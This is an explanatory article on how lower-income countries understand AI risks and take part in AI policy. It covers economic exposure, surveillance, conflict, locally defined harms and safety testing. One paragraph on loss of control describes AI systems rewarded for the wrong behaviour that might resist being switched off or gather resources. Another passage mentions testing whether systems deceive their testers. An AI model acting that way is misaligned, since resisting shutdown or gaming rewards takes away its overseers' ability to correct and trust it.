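# Awareness of AI risks in lower-income countries and the part local discussion plays in AI policy

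## Background: where AI is built, where it is used, and what raising awareness means

Work on awareness of artificial intelligence (AI) risks in lower-income countries concerns how much people and governments there know about the harm AI can cause, and whether that knowledge gives them a say in how the world handles the technology. Companies in China and a few rich countries build the most capable systems, but people use them almost everywhere, including in countries that had no part in designing, testing or regulating them. Some researchers, campaigners and officials think that lower-income countries should debate AI's risks for themselves, and that such debate changes which problems governments address and which rules they adopt. Others think the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

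### Income groups and the "Global South"

The World Bank sorts economies by gross national income (GNI) per person, which is what a country's residents earn in a year, at home and abroad, divided by the population. It converts this figure into US dollars using a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. Every 1 July it places each economy in one of four groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle or high income. The current list covers 218 economies and applies until the end of June 2027, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). The classification helps determine which countries can get cheap loans and development aid.

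"Lower-income countries" means every country in the bottom three World Bank income groups. "Low-income" means only the poorest group, which now has under 10% of the world's people, down from more than half in 1987, according to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* Most people in lower-income countries therefore live in middle-income ones. China is in the upper-middle group, although Chinese companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Arguments about lower-income countries and AI are mostly about the other countries in these groups.

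A country can change income groups for reasons that have little to do with daily life. Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because a census lowered its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per head. Jordan moved up after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Viet Nam moved up in the usual way, through several years of fast growth. The groups are also based on average income, so a middle-income country can have both software engineers who work with AI all day and villages without reliable electricity.

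Unlike the income groups, "Global South" has no published thresholds. It is a loose political name for most of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and authors differ on which countries it includes. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", which they define by history rather than income. They use it for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and whose people others have treated as racial minorities. Microsoft counts the United Arab Emirates and Singapore as part of the "Global North" in its statistics on AI use. *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, an article on the Polish business site Forsal.pl, criticises this choice as misleading.

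The table below gives the income thresholds that applied until June 2026, which the World Bank adjusts every year for inflation. It also gives each income group's share of the world's colocation data-centre capacity in June 2025, from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software. The owner of a colocation centre rents out its space and power to other firms.

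| Income group | GNI per person, 2024 | Share of colocation capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,135 or less | under 0.1% |
| Lower-middle | $1,136 to $4,495 | 5% |
| Upper-middle | $4,496 to $13,935 | 18% |
| High | more than $13,935 | 77% |

### Where companies build AI

Training AI systems and answering users' requests both require large data centres, so data-centre capacity is a rough guide to where AI can be built. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but an estimated 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, while the United States has nearly 45%, according to figures reported by the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM in October 2026. The African estimate comes from an industry body, the Africa Data Centres Association, whose members would like to see more building, but even a generous correction would leave a very wide gap. Africa has 360 megawatts in operation, 238 under construction and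 656 in the pipeline, according to *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The association expects Africa's share to stay about the same even if all the announced projects are finished, because construction elsewhere is speeding up.

Capacity is an imperfect measure, because many data centres run banking or email and no AI, and a country without its own can rent computing power from abroad. So far, renting has not closed the gap. The United States accounted for about 87% of world exports of cloud computing and data storage between 2016 and 2021, and the World Bank found that 84% of US exports went to high-income countries, 14% to upper-middle-income countries, 2% to lower-middle-income countries and almost none to low-income countries.

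High-income countries also have 85% of AI start-ups and 91% of the venture capital that AI start-ups have raised. Patents are the exception, because Chinese applicants filed 66% of the world's generative-AI patents between 2014 and 2023. (Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or computer code on request.) Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a university or start-up elsewhere can adapt one to a local language without paying to train its own from scratch.

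Okolo and Raji argue that this concentration extends to rulemaking. The companies with the computers and the talent set working norms that other countries have to accept, and those companies' home governments have the most influence in negotiations. One of the main disputes is how far this is true and whether anything can offset it.

### Where people use it

AI use has spread much further than AI development. Microsoft publishes the most regular estimates of use across countries. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of people aged 15 to 64 in the "Global North" used a generative AI tool, compared with 16.2% in the "Global South" and 18.8% worldwide, according to Microsoft figures reported in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar en el mundo* (2026).

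Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the northern and southern groups as widening. In percentage points, it grew from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in the first quarter of 2026 and 12.6 in the second. The ratio hardly changed, because use in each group grew by roughly a quarter. The northern rate was about 1.75 times the southern one in early 2025 and about 1.78 times by mid-2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes the gap to electricity, internet access and digital skills. Internet access differs most, with 90.1% of people in the northern group having it and 65.7% in the southern.

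These are one company's estimates and need some care. Microsoft bases them on data from its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. According to Forsal.pl, a single visit to any of 19 AI tools counts a person as a user, and some analysts doubt that the method works well in countries where few people use Microsoft products. Microsoft has said that it does not yet count some newer services and expects a wider measure to raise China's figure in particular, as the Finnish site ETN reported in *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. Microsoft also sells AI, so it has a commercial reason to present low use as a problem to solve. Gyekye, the company's head of government affairs for Africa, calls closing the gap "an economic imperative" in *Building Africa’s AI Future on Trust*.

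Other counts give very different totals. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which puts generative AI use at about 53% of the world's population. The country rates Exame cites from the same index, such as 28.3% for the United States, are identical to Microsoft's for late 2025, so the 53% must come from a broader way of counting. The ranking of countries is more reliable than the estimated level of use. The Stanford researchers also find that use rises closely with income.

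Averages for the "Global South" also combine countries with very different rates. In the second quarter of 2026 the rate was 27.9% in Viet Nam, 14.8% in Indonesia and 13.4% in Thailand, according to the Microsoft figures in VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á*. Viet Nam is within a point of the northern average, while Thailand, which has been an upper-middle-income country for longer, has about half Viet Nam's rate. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* gives 25.9% for Colombia and 20.2% for Brazil.

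Middle-income countries already supply a large share of AI companies' users. More than 40% of visits to ChatGPT in mid-2025 came from these countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Less than 1% came from low-income countries. In March 2024, however, internet users in middle-income countries averaged fewer than 0.4 visits a month, against nearly three in high-income countries. Use there also leans towards study. Blu Radio reports that homework questions to Microsoft's Copilot are 32.3% more common in the "Global South" than in the world as a whole.

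These numbers leave out people who are affected by AI but don't use it themselves. A lender may use AI to score loan applications, for example, and a welfare office may use it to choose which claims to investigate. Many people can be affected in this way even in a country where few use AI.

### Skills, risks and public debate

"Raising awareness of AI" can refer to three activities, and programmes often mix them.

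The most common form of awareness raising is teaching people to use AI. The World Bank lists digital skills, which it calls "competency", among the four foundations a country needs for AI, along with connectivity, computing power and locally relevant data. A course that teaches this succeeds if more people use the tools and use them well. The usual name for the result is AI literacy, which normally includes some knowledge of the tools' limits.

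Teaching people about AI's risks has the narrower aim of AI risk literacy, which means knowing enough about how AI can cause harm to judge a use, a claim or a policy. A farmer who knows that a chatbot can sound confident when it is wrong will check a pesticide dose before spraying. A voter who knows that software can clone a politician's voice will wait before forwarding a recording. There are two broad kinds of risk. Model risk comes from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with an attack. Deployment risk comes from how and where people use a system. Even a simple program can create it, for instance by cutting off welfare payments when claimants have no way to appeal.

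Organising public debate about policy has a different aim, which is for people, most of them without technical training, to argue about what their government should do and for officials to hear them. Capital FM reports on a new body meant to encourage such debate, a six-member council that an organisation called the Samawati Collective has set up to look at AI in Africa from the public's perspective. The council will commission research, hold public discussions and advise governments, but it will not regulate anything or run AI projects.

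AI use, awareness of its risks and participation in policy need separate evidence, because one can increase without the others. A course in writing good prompts can raise a country's rate of AI use without making students better at spotting false claims. People can learn a lot about faked video and still have no way to reach the ministry drafting the rules, and a public hearing can collect opinions from people who first heard of AI risks that morning. If a workshop improves its participants' test scores, that is a reason to run it again, but not yet a reason to expect it to change the law.

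### Agendas, strategies, laws and standards

If public debate affects law, it often does so through agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems people treat as needing a decision rather than influencing the decision itself.

Suppose a ministry invites experts from telecoms firms, banks and universities to help write its AI plan. They discuss data centres, investment and training, but nobody mentions people whom a lending app has rejected without giving a reason. The finished plan contains no right to an explanation, although nobody argued against one. Now suppose a consumer group has spent the previous year collecting such cases and a newspaper has printed them, so the minister adds the issue to the discussion. The ministry may still side with the lenders, but the consumer group has set part of the agenda. Maurice Otieno, co-founder of the Samawati Collective, told Capital FM that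 meetings on AI strategy had plenty of expertise on infrastructure and investment and "very little on what any of it means for ordinary people".

The results of such meetings vary a good deal in how binding they are. A national AI strategy states a government's aims for the technology, usually without creating any legal duty. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's strategy as non-binding guidance that could prepare the way for a binding agreement. Strategies are quick to produce. Six African countries had a national strategy in July 2024, and Mzekandaba counts 15 by early 2026.

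Laws are binding, and a regulator or court can punish those who break them. Bills on AI were before the parliaments of Nigeria and Kenya when Okolo and Raji wrote. A law can also affect people in other countries. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by level of risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. Some scholars expect other countries to copy it, or to comply with it for the sake of trade, much as they did with the Union's data-protection rules. Passing a law does not guarantee its enforcement. More than 40 African countries have a data-protection law or authority, Mzekandaba reports, but many of the authorities are short of staff, money and technical skill.

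A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure. For example, a standards body might set out a method for measuring how often a speech-recognition system mishears Swahili speakers. Developers can ignore the method until a law, a contract or a large buyer requires it. If a health ministry writes it into its purchasing terms, every company that wants the ministry's business has to run the test. Standards get little public attention because they start out voluntary, and the people who draft them can have more influence than they appear to.

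### The main forums

Governments have discussed AI's risks in many places, and a few dates are enough to place the rest:

- 2023: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the first in a series of international AI summits.
- 2024: the African Union, which has 55 member states, adopts its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy.
- 2026: the summit series reaches Delhi, and the United Nations holds its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

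### Four views

People who have thought about what lower-income countries should do about AI disagree fundamentally, and most hold some version of one of four views.

On one view, advanced AI could cause disasters that cross borders, and lower-income countries would suffer from them too, so they cannot leave the problem to the countries that build the systems.

Another view is that the people who live with AI should decide which of its harms count as risks, instead of adopting a list from abroad.

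Some economists and officials would put growth first. They think poor countries stand to lose more from adopting AI slowly than from its harms, and should spend their limited money on electricity, internet connections and skills.

Some people doubt that local debate can change much, however well informed it is, because a few companies and powerful governments make the decisions that matter.

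## The view that advanced AI is a danger lower-income countries cannot leave to others

People who hold the first of these views worry most about AI more capable than today's and what it would do to countries that are already fragile. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) asked whether "Global South" countries could influence how the world governs catastrophic AI risk. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for trying. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper, and three of its five authors had worked with the ILINA Program, which researches AI safety.

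People who hold this view argue that advanced AI from rich countries and China will do the most damage where states, economies and courts are already weak. They also think that poorer countries will struggle to keep harmful AI out once it exists, so these countries need to influence it while companies are still developing it.

### What the CIGI authors expected AI to do

Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. In 2024 they expected leading models to outperform humans at many such tasks, from scientific research to engineering, within five to ten years (about 2029 to 2034). They listed abilities such as solving general problems, learning continually and applying past experience to unfamiliar tasks. They also expected a system to accept a long-term goal, choose between plans and adapt to changing circumstances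 with little or no human help. As an example of what AI agents could already do, they cited phoning a pizzeria to place an order.

Much of this forecast came true early. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. The forecast has not fully come true, because models still need people to judge which results matter, and robots lag well behind software. Even in customer support, where companies have used chatbots for years, AI resolves only 9% of conversations alone, while 76% involve both AI and a person. These figures are from Cresta, which sells AI to call centres, and are reported in ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026).

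The forecast of capabilities was therefore, if anything, too cautious. The forecast of harm is a separate matter, and the paper describes six ways the harm could come about.

### How poor countries could lose their export advantage

Lower-income countries are already vulnerable because they depend on cheap labour. American companies pay Filipinos to answer support calls because it costs less in Manila than in Chicago, and companies have manufactured goods in poorer countries for the same reason. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), exporting manufactured goods has been the most reliable way for poor countries to catch up with rich ones, partly because factories become more productive with practice even where government is weak.

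Automation reduces this advantage by making wages a smaller part of the cost. Suppose a call costs a company $6 with staff at home and $2 with staff abroad. If an AI system that can run anywhere handles the call for 50 cents, the difference in wages no longer matters. Abungu and colleagues expect this to happen first in online work, such as IT services and telemarketing, and later in factories as AI improves robots. Companies would then bring work back to rich countries, which economists call reshoring.

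AI can also worsen a country's terms of trade, the price it gets for its exports relative to what it pays for imports, even if no work moves. If competition from machines cuts the price of call-centre work by 20%, a country that used to sell ten hours of it to buy an imported tool must now sell twelve and a half. The profits from the machines go mostly to the few countries where companies develop them. Abungu and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, fear that poorer countries would be left with uncompetitive economies and less money for health and education.

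*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses an economic model to show that a country could lose income in this way without losing any export orders. For example, an accounting firm that serves local customers may replace some of its staff with a foreign AI agent. Part of what its customers pay then goes abroad, and the country has to earn the foreign currency to cover it.

The main relationship is simple if exporters use no AI themselves and trade balances. Call national income E and the output of goods that can be traded internationally Y. Residents spend a share *a* of their income on tradable goods and a share *b* on local services that use AI agents. Those services pass a share *m* of their revenue to foreign suppliers. Tradable output has to pay for both, so Y = aE + bmE, which gives:

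E = Y / (a + bm)

With invented values of 30 for Y, 0.3 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, income is 100 before the agents arrive. If local services then start sending 10% of their revenue abroad, income falls to about 88. Tradable output would have to grow by about 13% to keep income at 100.

This result applies when wages have already fallen to the lowest level people will accept, so some workers displaced by AI do not find other paid work. People may still be able to buy more than before if AI makes services cheap enough, which depends on who keeps the savings. Using Brazil's national accounts as a reference, Levy Yeyati calculates that if foreign suppliers keep more than about 15% of the saving, further use of agents in local services lowers the country's value added (its output minus the inputs it buys in), however little the agents cost to run. The threshold is higher for exporters, at about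 66%, because they can use agents to sell more abroad. Suppliers may also be able to charge more when contracts are renewed, because going back to human staff costs more as local skills fade.

Levy Yeyati's accounts predate generative AI, and the model varies suppliers' costs and bargaining power because nobody has good data on them. The model shows how a loss could happen but does not show that one is under way.

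### What has happened to jobs so far

On average, workers in poorer countries are less exposed to AI. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, found a similar pattern across 141 countries. They used International Labour Organization researchers' scores for how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up, and averaged them for each country, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. Luxembourg scored highest at 0.37 and Burundi lowest at 0.14, largely because few people in Burundi work in offices. A high score can mean higher productivity as well as lost jobs.

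Still, a country can have few exposed jobs and depend heavily on them. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Families may also depend on exposed jobs in another country. Money that migrants send home from Russia equals 37% of Tajikistan's GDP, and taking it into account raises Tajikistan's exposure from below average to above average, according to Murugan and colleagues.

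The World Bank reports that generative AI has already cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the most exposed white-collar occupations where it can readily replace workers. The Bank also finds that the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in lower-income countries between 2012 and 2023, but this is weak reassurance because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, near the end of that period.

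The Philippines is a better test, since outsourcing makes up about a tenth of its economy. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and its contact-centre segment added roughly 60,000 workers (Punongbayan, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*). American companies have kept hiring cheap labour abroad during the AI boom (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). Yet the research firm Revelio Labs finds that call-centre employment worldwide has fallen for eight quarters in a row (ETV Bharat). The fall began in high-income countries. One likely explanation is that companies have automated expensive jobs at home before cheap ones abroad, the reverse of what the reshoring argument predicts.

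Growth in the total can hide individual losses. A Filipino content writer told the BBC of losing a job after editing AI-generated text for the employer (MyJoyOnline, *'I feel like I dug my own grave'*). In the same article, the head of the Philippine industry association said companies are taking longer to decide whether to send work offshore, but also blamed weak global demand. Evidence on programmers is thinner. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) covers 4,509 firms with a presence in India and reports no shift of technical hiring towards offshore staff after firms adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. Its estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the effects differed between locations.

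For much of Africa, the concern is about jobs that companies may never create. Many English-speaking African countries have spent the past decade trying to attract outsourcing, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) warns that automation is eroding their advantage. Rethink Priorities has the same worry about countries that have yet to industrialise, but points out that the manufacturing route to development was already narrowing before AI, so AI would be responsible for only part of the loss. Employment statistics cannot show how large that part is, because they do not count jobs in factories that were never built.

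### Five other dangers

The second danger is deadlier conflict, to which many of these countries are vulnerable because they already have wars. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and colleagues argue that leaders will start wars more readily if they can send drones instead of soldiers, and that AI will let small groups carry out attacks that once needed an army. They also fear that AI could help people design biological weapons. Some object that militias will not be able to get such systems, but they reply that foreign powers already arm factions they favour, and that armed groups can adapt or smuggle commercial drones. There is good evidence that drones and AI-assisted targeting are already used in war. However, Abungu and colleagues do not show that AI has made wars more common or more deadly, and the fear of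 new biological weapons is a forecast.

The evidence on authoritarian rule is stronger. Many countries in the "Global South" have a recent history of dictatorship, and their data-protection laws, courts and civil society are often too weak to restrain the government. Abungu and colleagues cite reports that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe have used AI-powered surveillance against journalists, politicians and activists. More capable systems would make this cheaper, because a government could leave AI agents running indefinitely to track its critics. Armed machines might also carry out orders that soldiers would refuse. Both are predictions, but they extend what some governments already do.

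Rethink Priorities adds an economic reason to expect such rule to last. Rulers have often given people schools, roads and some say in government because they needed a productive workforce. If machines do more of the work, rulers lose part of that motive, while surveillance makes protest riskier. Demand for the minerals in AI hardware could also weaken the motive, by giving some rulers income that does not depend on their citizens' work. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, rare-earth mining for Chinese industry helped finance the military regime.

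Abungu and colleagues base their argument about manipulation on trust and education. In surveys, people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa report more trust in AI than people in richer countries do, and average schooling is lower in much of the "Global South". Abungu and colleagues expect future systems to know more about each user and to sound like a friend, which would make their advice harder to resist. However, people who say they trust AI are not necessarily easy to fool, and the evidence on education comes from studies of misinformation, not of manipulation by AI. Murugan and colleagues note that groups whose jobs are more exposed to AI, such as people in richer countries, are less optimistic about it, so people in poorer countries may trust AI more partly because their jobs are less exposed.

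Cultural subordination is the fifth danger. Western films, television and software already have great influence elsewhere, and AI companies train models mostly on text from the internet, where some parts of the world are over-represented. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that human raters prefer. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that found more secular values in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo than in the earlier GPT-3 and attributed the change to this process. Researchers can measure such bias, as they can measure failures in local languages, but it is harder to show that a biased model changes its users' beliefs. Abungu and colleagues also doubt that further training on local data would help much, but they offer little evidence for this.

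For the last danger, loss of control, the paper names no weakness specific to lower-income countries. A developer may describe an AI system's goal badly or reward the wrong behaviour, so that the system learns to pursue something else. Early examples were harmless, such as programs that won a game by exploiting a bug. A much more capable system might resist being switched off or gather resources to protect its goal, and in the worst case this could kill everyone, whatever country they live in. The paper adds that it would be especially unjust for people in poorer countries to die from a technology that mainly benefits others, and that many of their communities have traditions of caring for future generations. This danger relies more on forecasts than the other five do, but a country's poverty or bad governance affects it least.

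### National rules as a last line of defence

*Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters* (Podar, 2025) argues that a small country has reason to write its own AI rules even if the worst dangers come from abroad, because international rules can weaken and national ones are then the "final line of defense". When Podar wrote, President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, in January 2025, and with it some of the main American safety requirements. A country that relies on rules made elsewhere can lose its protection through an election in which its citizens have no vote. Podar adds that few people work on AI policy in these countries, so even a small contribution can make a difference.

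Abungu and colleagues are much less hopeful about national rules. They concede that domestic measures "may have limited usefulness", since people can use foreign AI services over the internet and get around a block with a virtual private network, which hides the user's location. Even China's internet controls do not stop everyone. A government could try to slow the computers that run a model, but those computers may be in another country.

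The two positions are compatible if they concern different risks. National law is a poor defence against model risk, for example when someone uses a foreign system to plan a cyberattack. It is much more effective against deployment risk, particularly when the state is the user, which is the kind of misuse Podar has most in mind. For example, a parliament can stop the police from buying facial-recognition cameras without blocking any website.

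But the government would be policing itself. Abungu and colleagues say that courts are often corrupt and campaigners often lack money. Where that is so, a government that wants to watch its critics can ignore its own rules or never pass them. The last line of defence is therefore probably strongest where abuse is least likely. It still helps in the many countries between those extremes, where officials buy a harmful system through carelessness and a court or newspaper can make them stop using it.

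### Weak capacity to adapt

Many people who work on AI policy accept that some dangerous systems will spread whatever governments do, so they want societies to adapt through better computer security, pandemic planning and regulators who can spot problems early. This is a troubling answer for lower-income countries, because many of them lack the institutions that adaptation requires. Suppose criminals use the same AI system to lock hospital patient records in two countries. Hospitals in a country with backups, security engineers on call and a national response team could recover in a day, while hospitals in a country with none of these could spend weeks working on paper.

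A company should therefore not judge a model safe to release just because its home country could cope with the misuse. This is a strong argument for making developers consider poorer countries, and it holds even if those countries have no AI policy of their own.

Two things weaken this argument. Some defences are easy to share. A software company, for example, can send a security fix to every customer in the world. AI could also supply some of the missing capacity. The World Bank thinks it will be especially valuable where trained professionals and reliable records are scarce, and could help doctors with diagnosis and governments with tax collection. Rethink Priorities agrees that such tools can help, but mostly where institutions already work. For example, software that finds unpaid tax will not raise money from powerful people if officials are afraid to prosecute them.

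Capacity also varies greatly among lower-income countries. India can train many more of its own security specialists than Burundi can. In *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) reject the argument that safety is a luxury for poor countries and suggest that regional bodies such as the African AI Council pool their scientists.

### What local awareness could prevent

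Even if all six dangers are real, local people may not be able to do much about some of them. The table lists whose decisions matter most for each danger and what better-informed citizens and officials could contribute.

| Danger | Whose decisions matter most | What local awareness could add |
|---|---|---|
| Lost export advantage | Foreign clients, AI suppliers and local firms that buy AI | Earlier retraining and tougher bargaining over contracts, but no way to stop automation abroad |
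| Deadlier conflict | Armed groups and the states that supply them | Support for arms controls, with little effect on the fighters |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | The country's own ministries, police and courts | Challenges to surveillance before the state has bought it |
| Manipulation | Developers and individual users | More checking and doubt among users |
| Cultural subordination | Developers and large buyers | Demand for local testing and data |
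| Loss of control | A few companies and their governments | Diplomatic pressure |

Awareness helps most directly against surveillance and manipulation, which people can resist where they live. It helps least directly against loss of control, the danger that depends most on frontier AI. Economic harm falls in between. A campaign in Manila will not stop an American bank from automating its calls, but the losses in local services that Levy Yeyati describes come from purchases by domestic firms, and a government that understands the problem can tax those purchases or preserve local skills.

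Abungu and colleagues recommend that governments respond to dangers that begin abroad by appointing expert groups on highly capable AI and forming coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. They also want researchers and civil society to push their own governments to act. Each step could fail. Citizens have to persuade a government with many other problems, the government has to find allies, and the allies need something that a company or a powerful state wants. Abungu and colleagues do not say what that would be, and they give no example of a coalition of poorer countries changing how a company develops AI.

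## The view that local people should define what counts as an AI risk

Abungu and colleagues took dangers that researchers in rich countries had already described and asked how each would affect poorer countries. Other authors object to starting there because they think the usual list of AI risks reflects the worries of the people who build AI and those who live near them, and that people elsewhere would draw up a different list. If they are right, a campaign that translates the usual list into Hausa or Quechua mostly teaches people about other countries' problems.

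### What the usual lists leave out

Some people who compile such lists partly agree. Participants in the Columbia Convening acknowledge in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) that existing lists probably give too much weight to AI developers' views and often miss the details of particular uses and communities.

Research on AI safety has a similar slant. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reviews 2,182 papers and finds that their abstracts usually describe what a model does, such as giving a forbidden answer, and not whom this hurts. 37% of the abstracts describe no harm at all. Studies with participants, audits and cases from systems in use make up about 1% of the evidence or less. The review looked for harm to Black communities, not people in lower-income countries, so it supports the complaint only indirectly. It also found little research on catastrophic harm, so worry about superintelligence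 (AI far more capable than any person) is unlikely to be why these papers leave out affected people.

The lists are broader than their critics suggest. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing lists in a database, which by 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 sources. Its seven domains include discrimination, systems that work worse for some groups, and growing inequality. But testers need more specific guidance than a broad category provides. *Astra* (2026), an Indian risk framework, gives caste bias as an example of a risk that Western lists lack. A general warning against discrimination covers caste in principle, but a company can test for race and gender bias and think that is enough, without ever trying a surname common among Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

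Asking people directly brings out harms that general categories would not suggest. For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, paid students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to find prompts that made image generators produce something harmful. The students submitted about 26,000 examples. When asked for a surgeon from the Ewe, a people of Ghana and its neighbours, a model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Indian students objected to pictures of a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple and of people keeping peacocks as pets, which is illegal in India. For about 85% of the examples, though, the students used only the ready-made options and wrote no comment of their own, so the standard categories seem incomplete but still useful.

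### How a model can pass every test and still do harm

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, explains the gap by distinguishing model risk from deployment risk. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. AI safety institutes mostly test for model risk, checking whether a system can deceive its testers or help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Orembo calls these concerns legitimate, but argues that Africans already suffer more from ordinary systems used by weak institutions, such as a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse or a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested.

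Orembo also gives the example of a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers. Suppose a bank buys a model that has passed every test a safety institute runs. The bank uses it to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and lends to anyone who scores above 80%. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 have payslips and 700 are market traders and other informal workers who earn cash. In both groups, 90% would repay.

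The model gives the salaried applicants about a 90% chance of repaying, which is correct. It has almost no data on the traders. In the old records it was trained on, people with so little paperwork repaid only 60% of the time, so it gives every trader a 60% chance. The bank lends to all 300 salaried workers and to none of the traders, although 630 of the traders would have repaid.

The bank cannot see the mistake in its own figures, because 270 of its 300 borrowers repay, as the model predicted, and it never learns whether the traders would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of the people the model rejects. If it lent to 50 of them and about 45 repaid, the error would be obvious. Testing the model for dangerous abilities cannot reveal the error, because it comes from combining the model with a cash economy, old records and the bank's cut-off.

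Orembo adds that safety rules written in rich countries assume working courts, regulators with real powers, jobs that leave records and a press that investigates. A rule that makes the bank publish how it scores people can help a lot where a rejected trader, a journalist or a regulator can use the information, but it changes little where nobody can act on it. Orembo therefore wants an African Union safety institute that would pool scarce experts and gather its own evidence, with civil society groups involved because they often see such harms first.

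One weakness of the credit example is that banks turned traders away long before AI. Whether the system harms them depends on what it replaced. If a loan officer who knew the market used to lend to them, they are worse off. If no bank ever lent to them, a model that could read their mobile-money payments might get them a first loan. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* advises against using AI for this kind of prediction, even if developers train it on local data, but it does not compare AI's errors with those of loan officers.

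### Replacing frontier risks or adding to them

Authors who want local people to define AI risks disagree about whether to keep the risks already on the agenda. Some would remove frontier risks or at least give them much lower priority. *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay by Singh and Vale for the AI Now Institute, takes the theoretical argument furthest. An existential risk usually means one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Singh and Vale argue that the size of a risk depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as on the threat itself, so several slower harms can together be existential for people with little protection. They name autonomous weapons, the loss of offshore work, and environmental damage from mining and discarded electronics. They think superintelligence attracts attention and money partly because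 it is easy to picture, and so distracts from these harms.

Singh and Vale are right that vulnerability matters, but Abungu and colleagues use the same weaknesses to argue that poorer countries should worry more about frontier AI. Singh and Vale also say that present harms are as grave as the feared future ones, without giving an estimate that would allow a comparison. One of their examples, the replacement of call-centre workers in the Philippines, has gone more slowly than they expected, as the industry was still adding jobs in 2025. They call AI apocalypses "far-off", but their newest references date from 2021, and AI has advanced very quickly since then.

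The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published a range of views in the series *AI Safety and the Global Majority*. The contributor closest to Singh and Vale is Kereopa-Yorke (2025), in *AI infrastructure's environmental costs clash with Pacific Island nations' needs*. Kereopa-Yorke, who is Māori, contrasts the rising seas that threaten Pacific islands with the electricity and water that data centres consume. Data centres' water use can reach 6% of a district's supply at peak times. The essay calls for Indigenous authority over data and for companies to report their energy and water use. It treats the control of superintelligence as a distraction, arguing that nobody can say exactly what they are trying to control. But testers do not need to define superintelligence to check whether a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers. Kereopa-Yorke also does not show that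 data centres take water from the islands themselves.

In *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies*, Ramlal (2025) wants to widen the meaning of safety to include Creole languages, control over local data, jobs in tourism and call centres, and the emigration of skilled workers. At Brookings' webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Ramlal suggested one global definition from which each region would draw what it needs. Such a broad definition makes it hard to say what is not a safety problem. A safety institute can test how well a system understands Trinidadian Creole, for example, but it has no test for the emigration of engineers.

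At the same webinar, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program kept frontier AI at the centre of the definition and asked how poverty, conflict and weak institutions would change its effects. Maia Levy Daniel, who covered Latin America, said that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety". The obvious candidate, *seguridad*, also means "security", so people may expect a campaign that uses the word to be about hacking.

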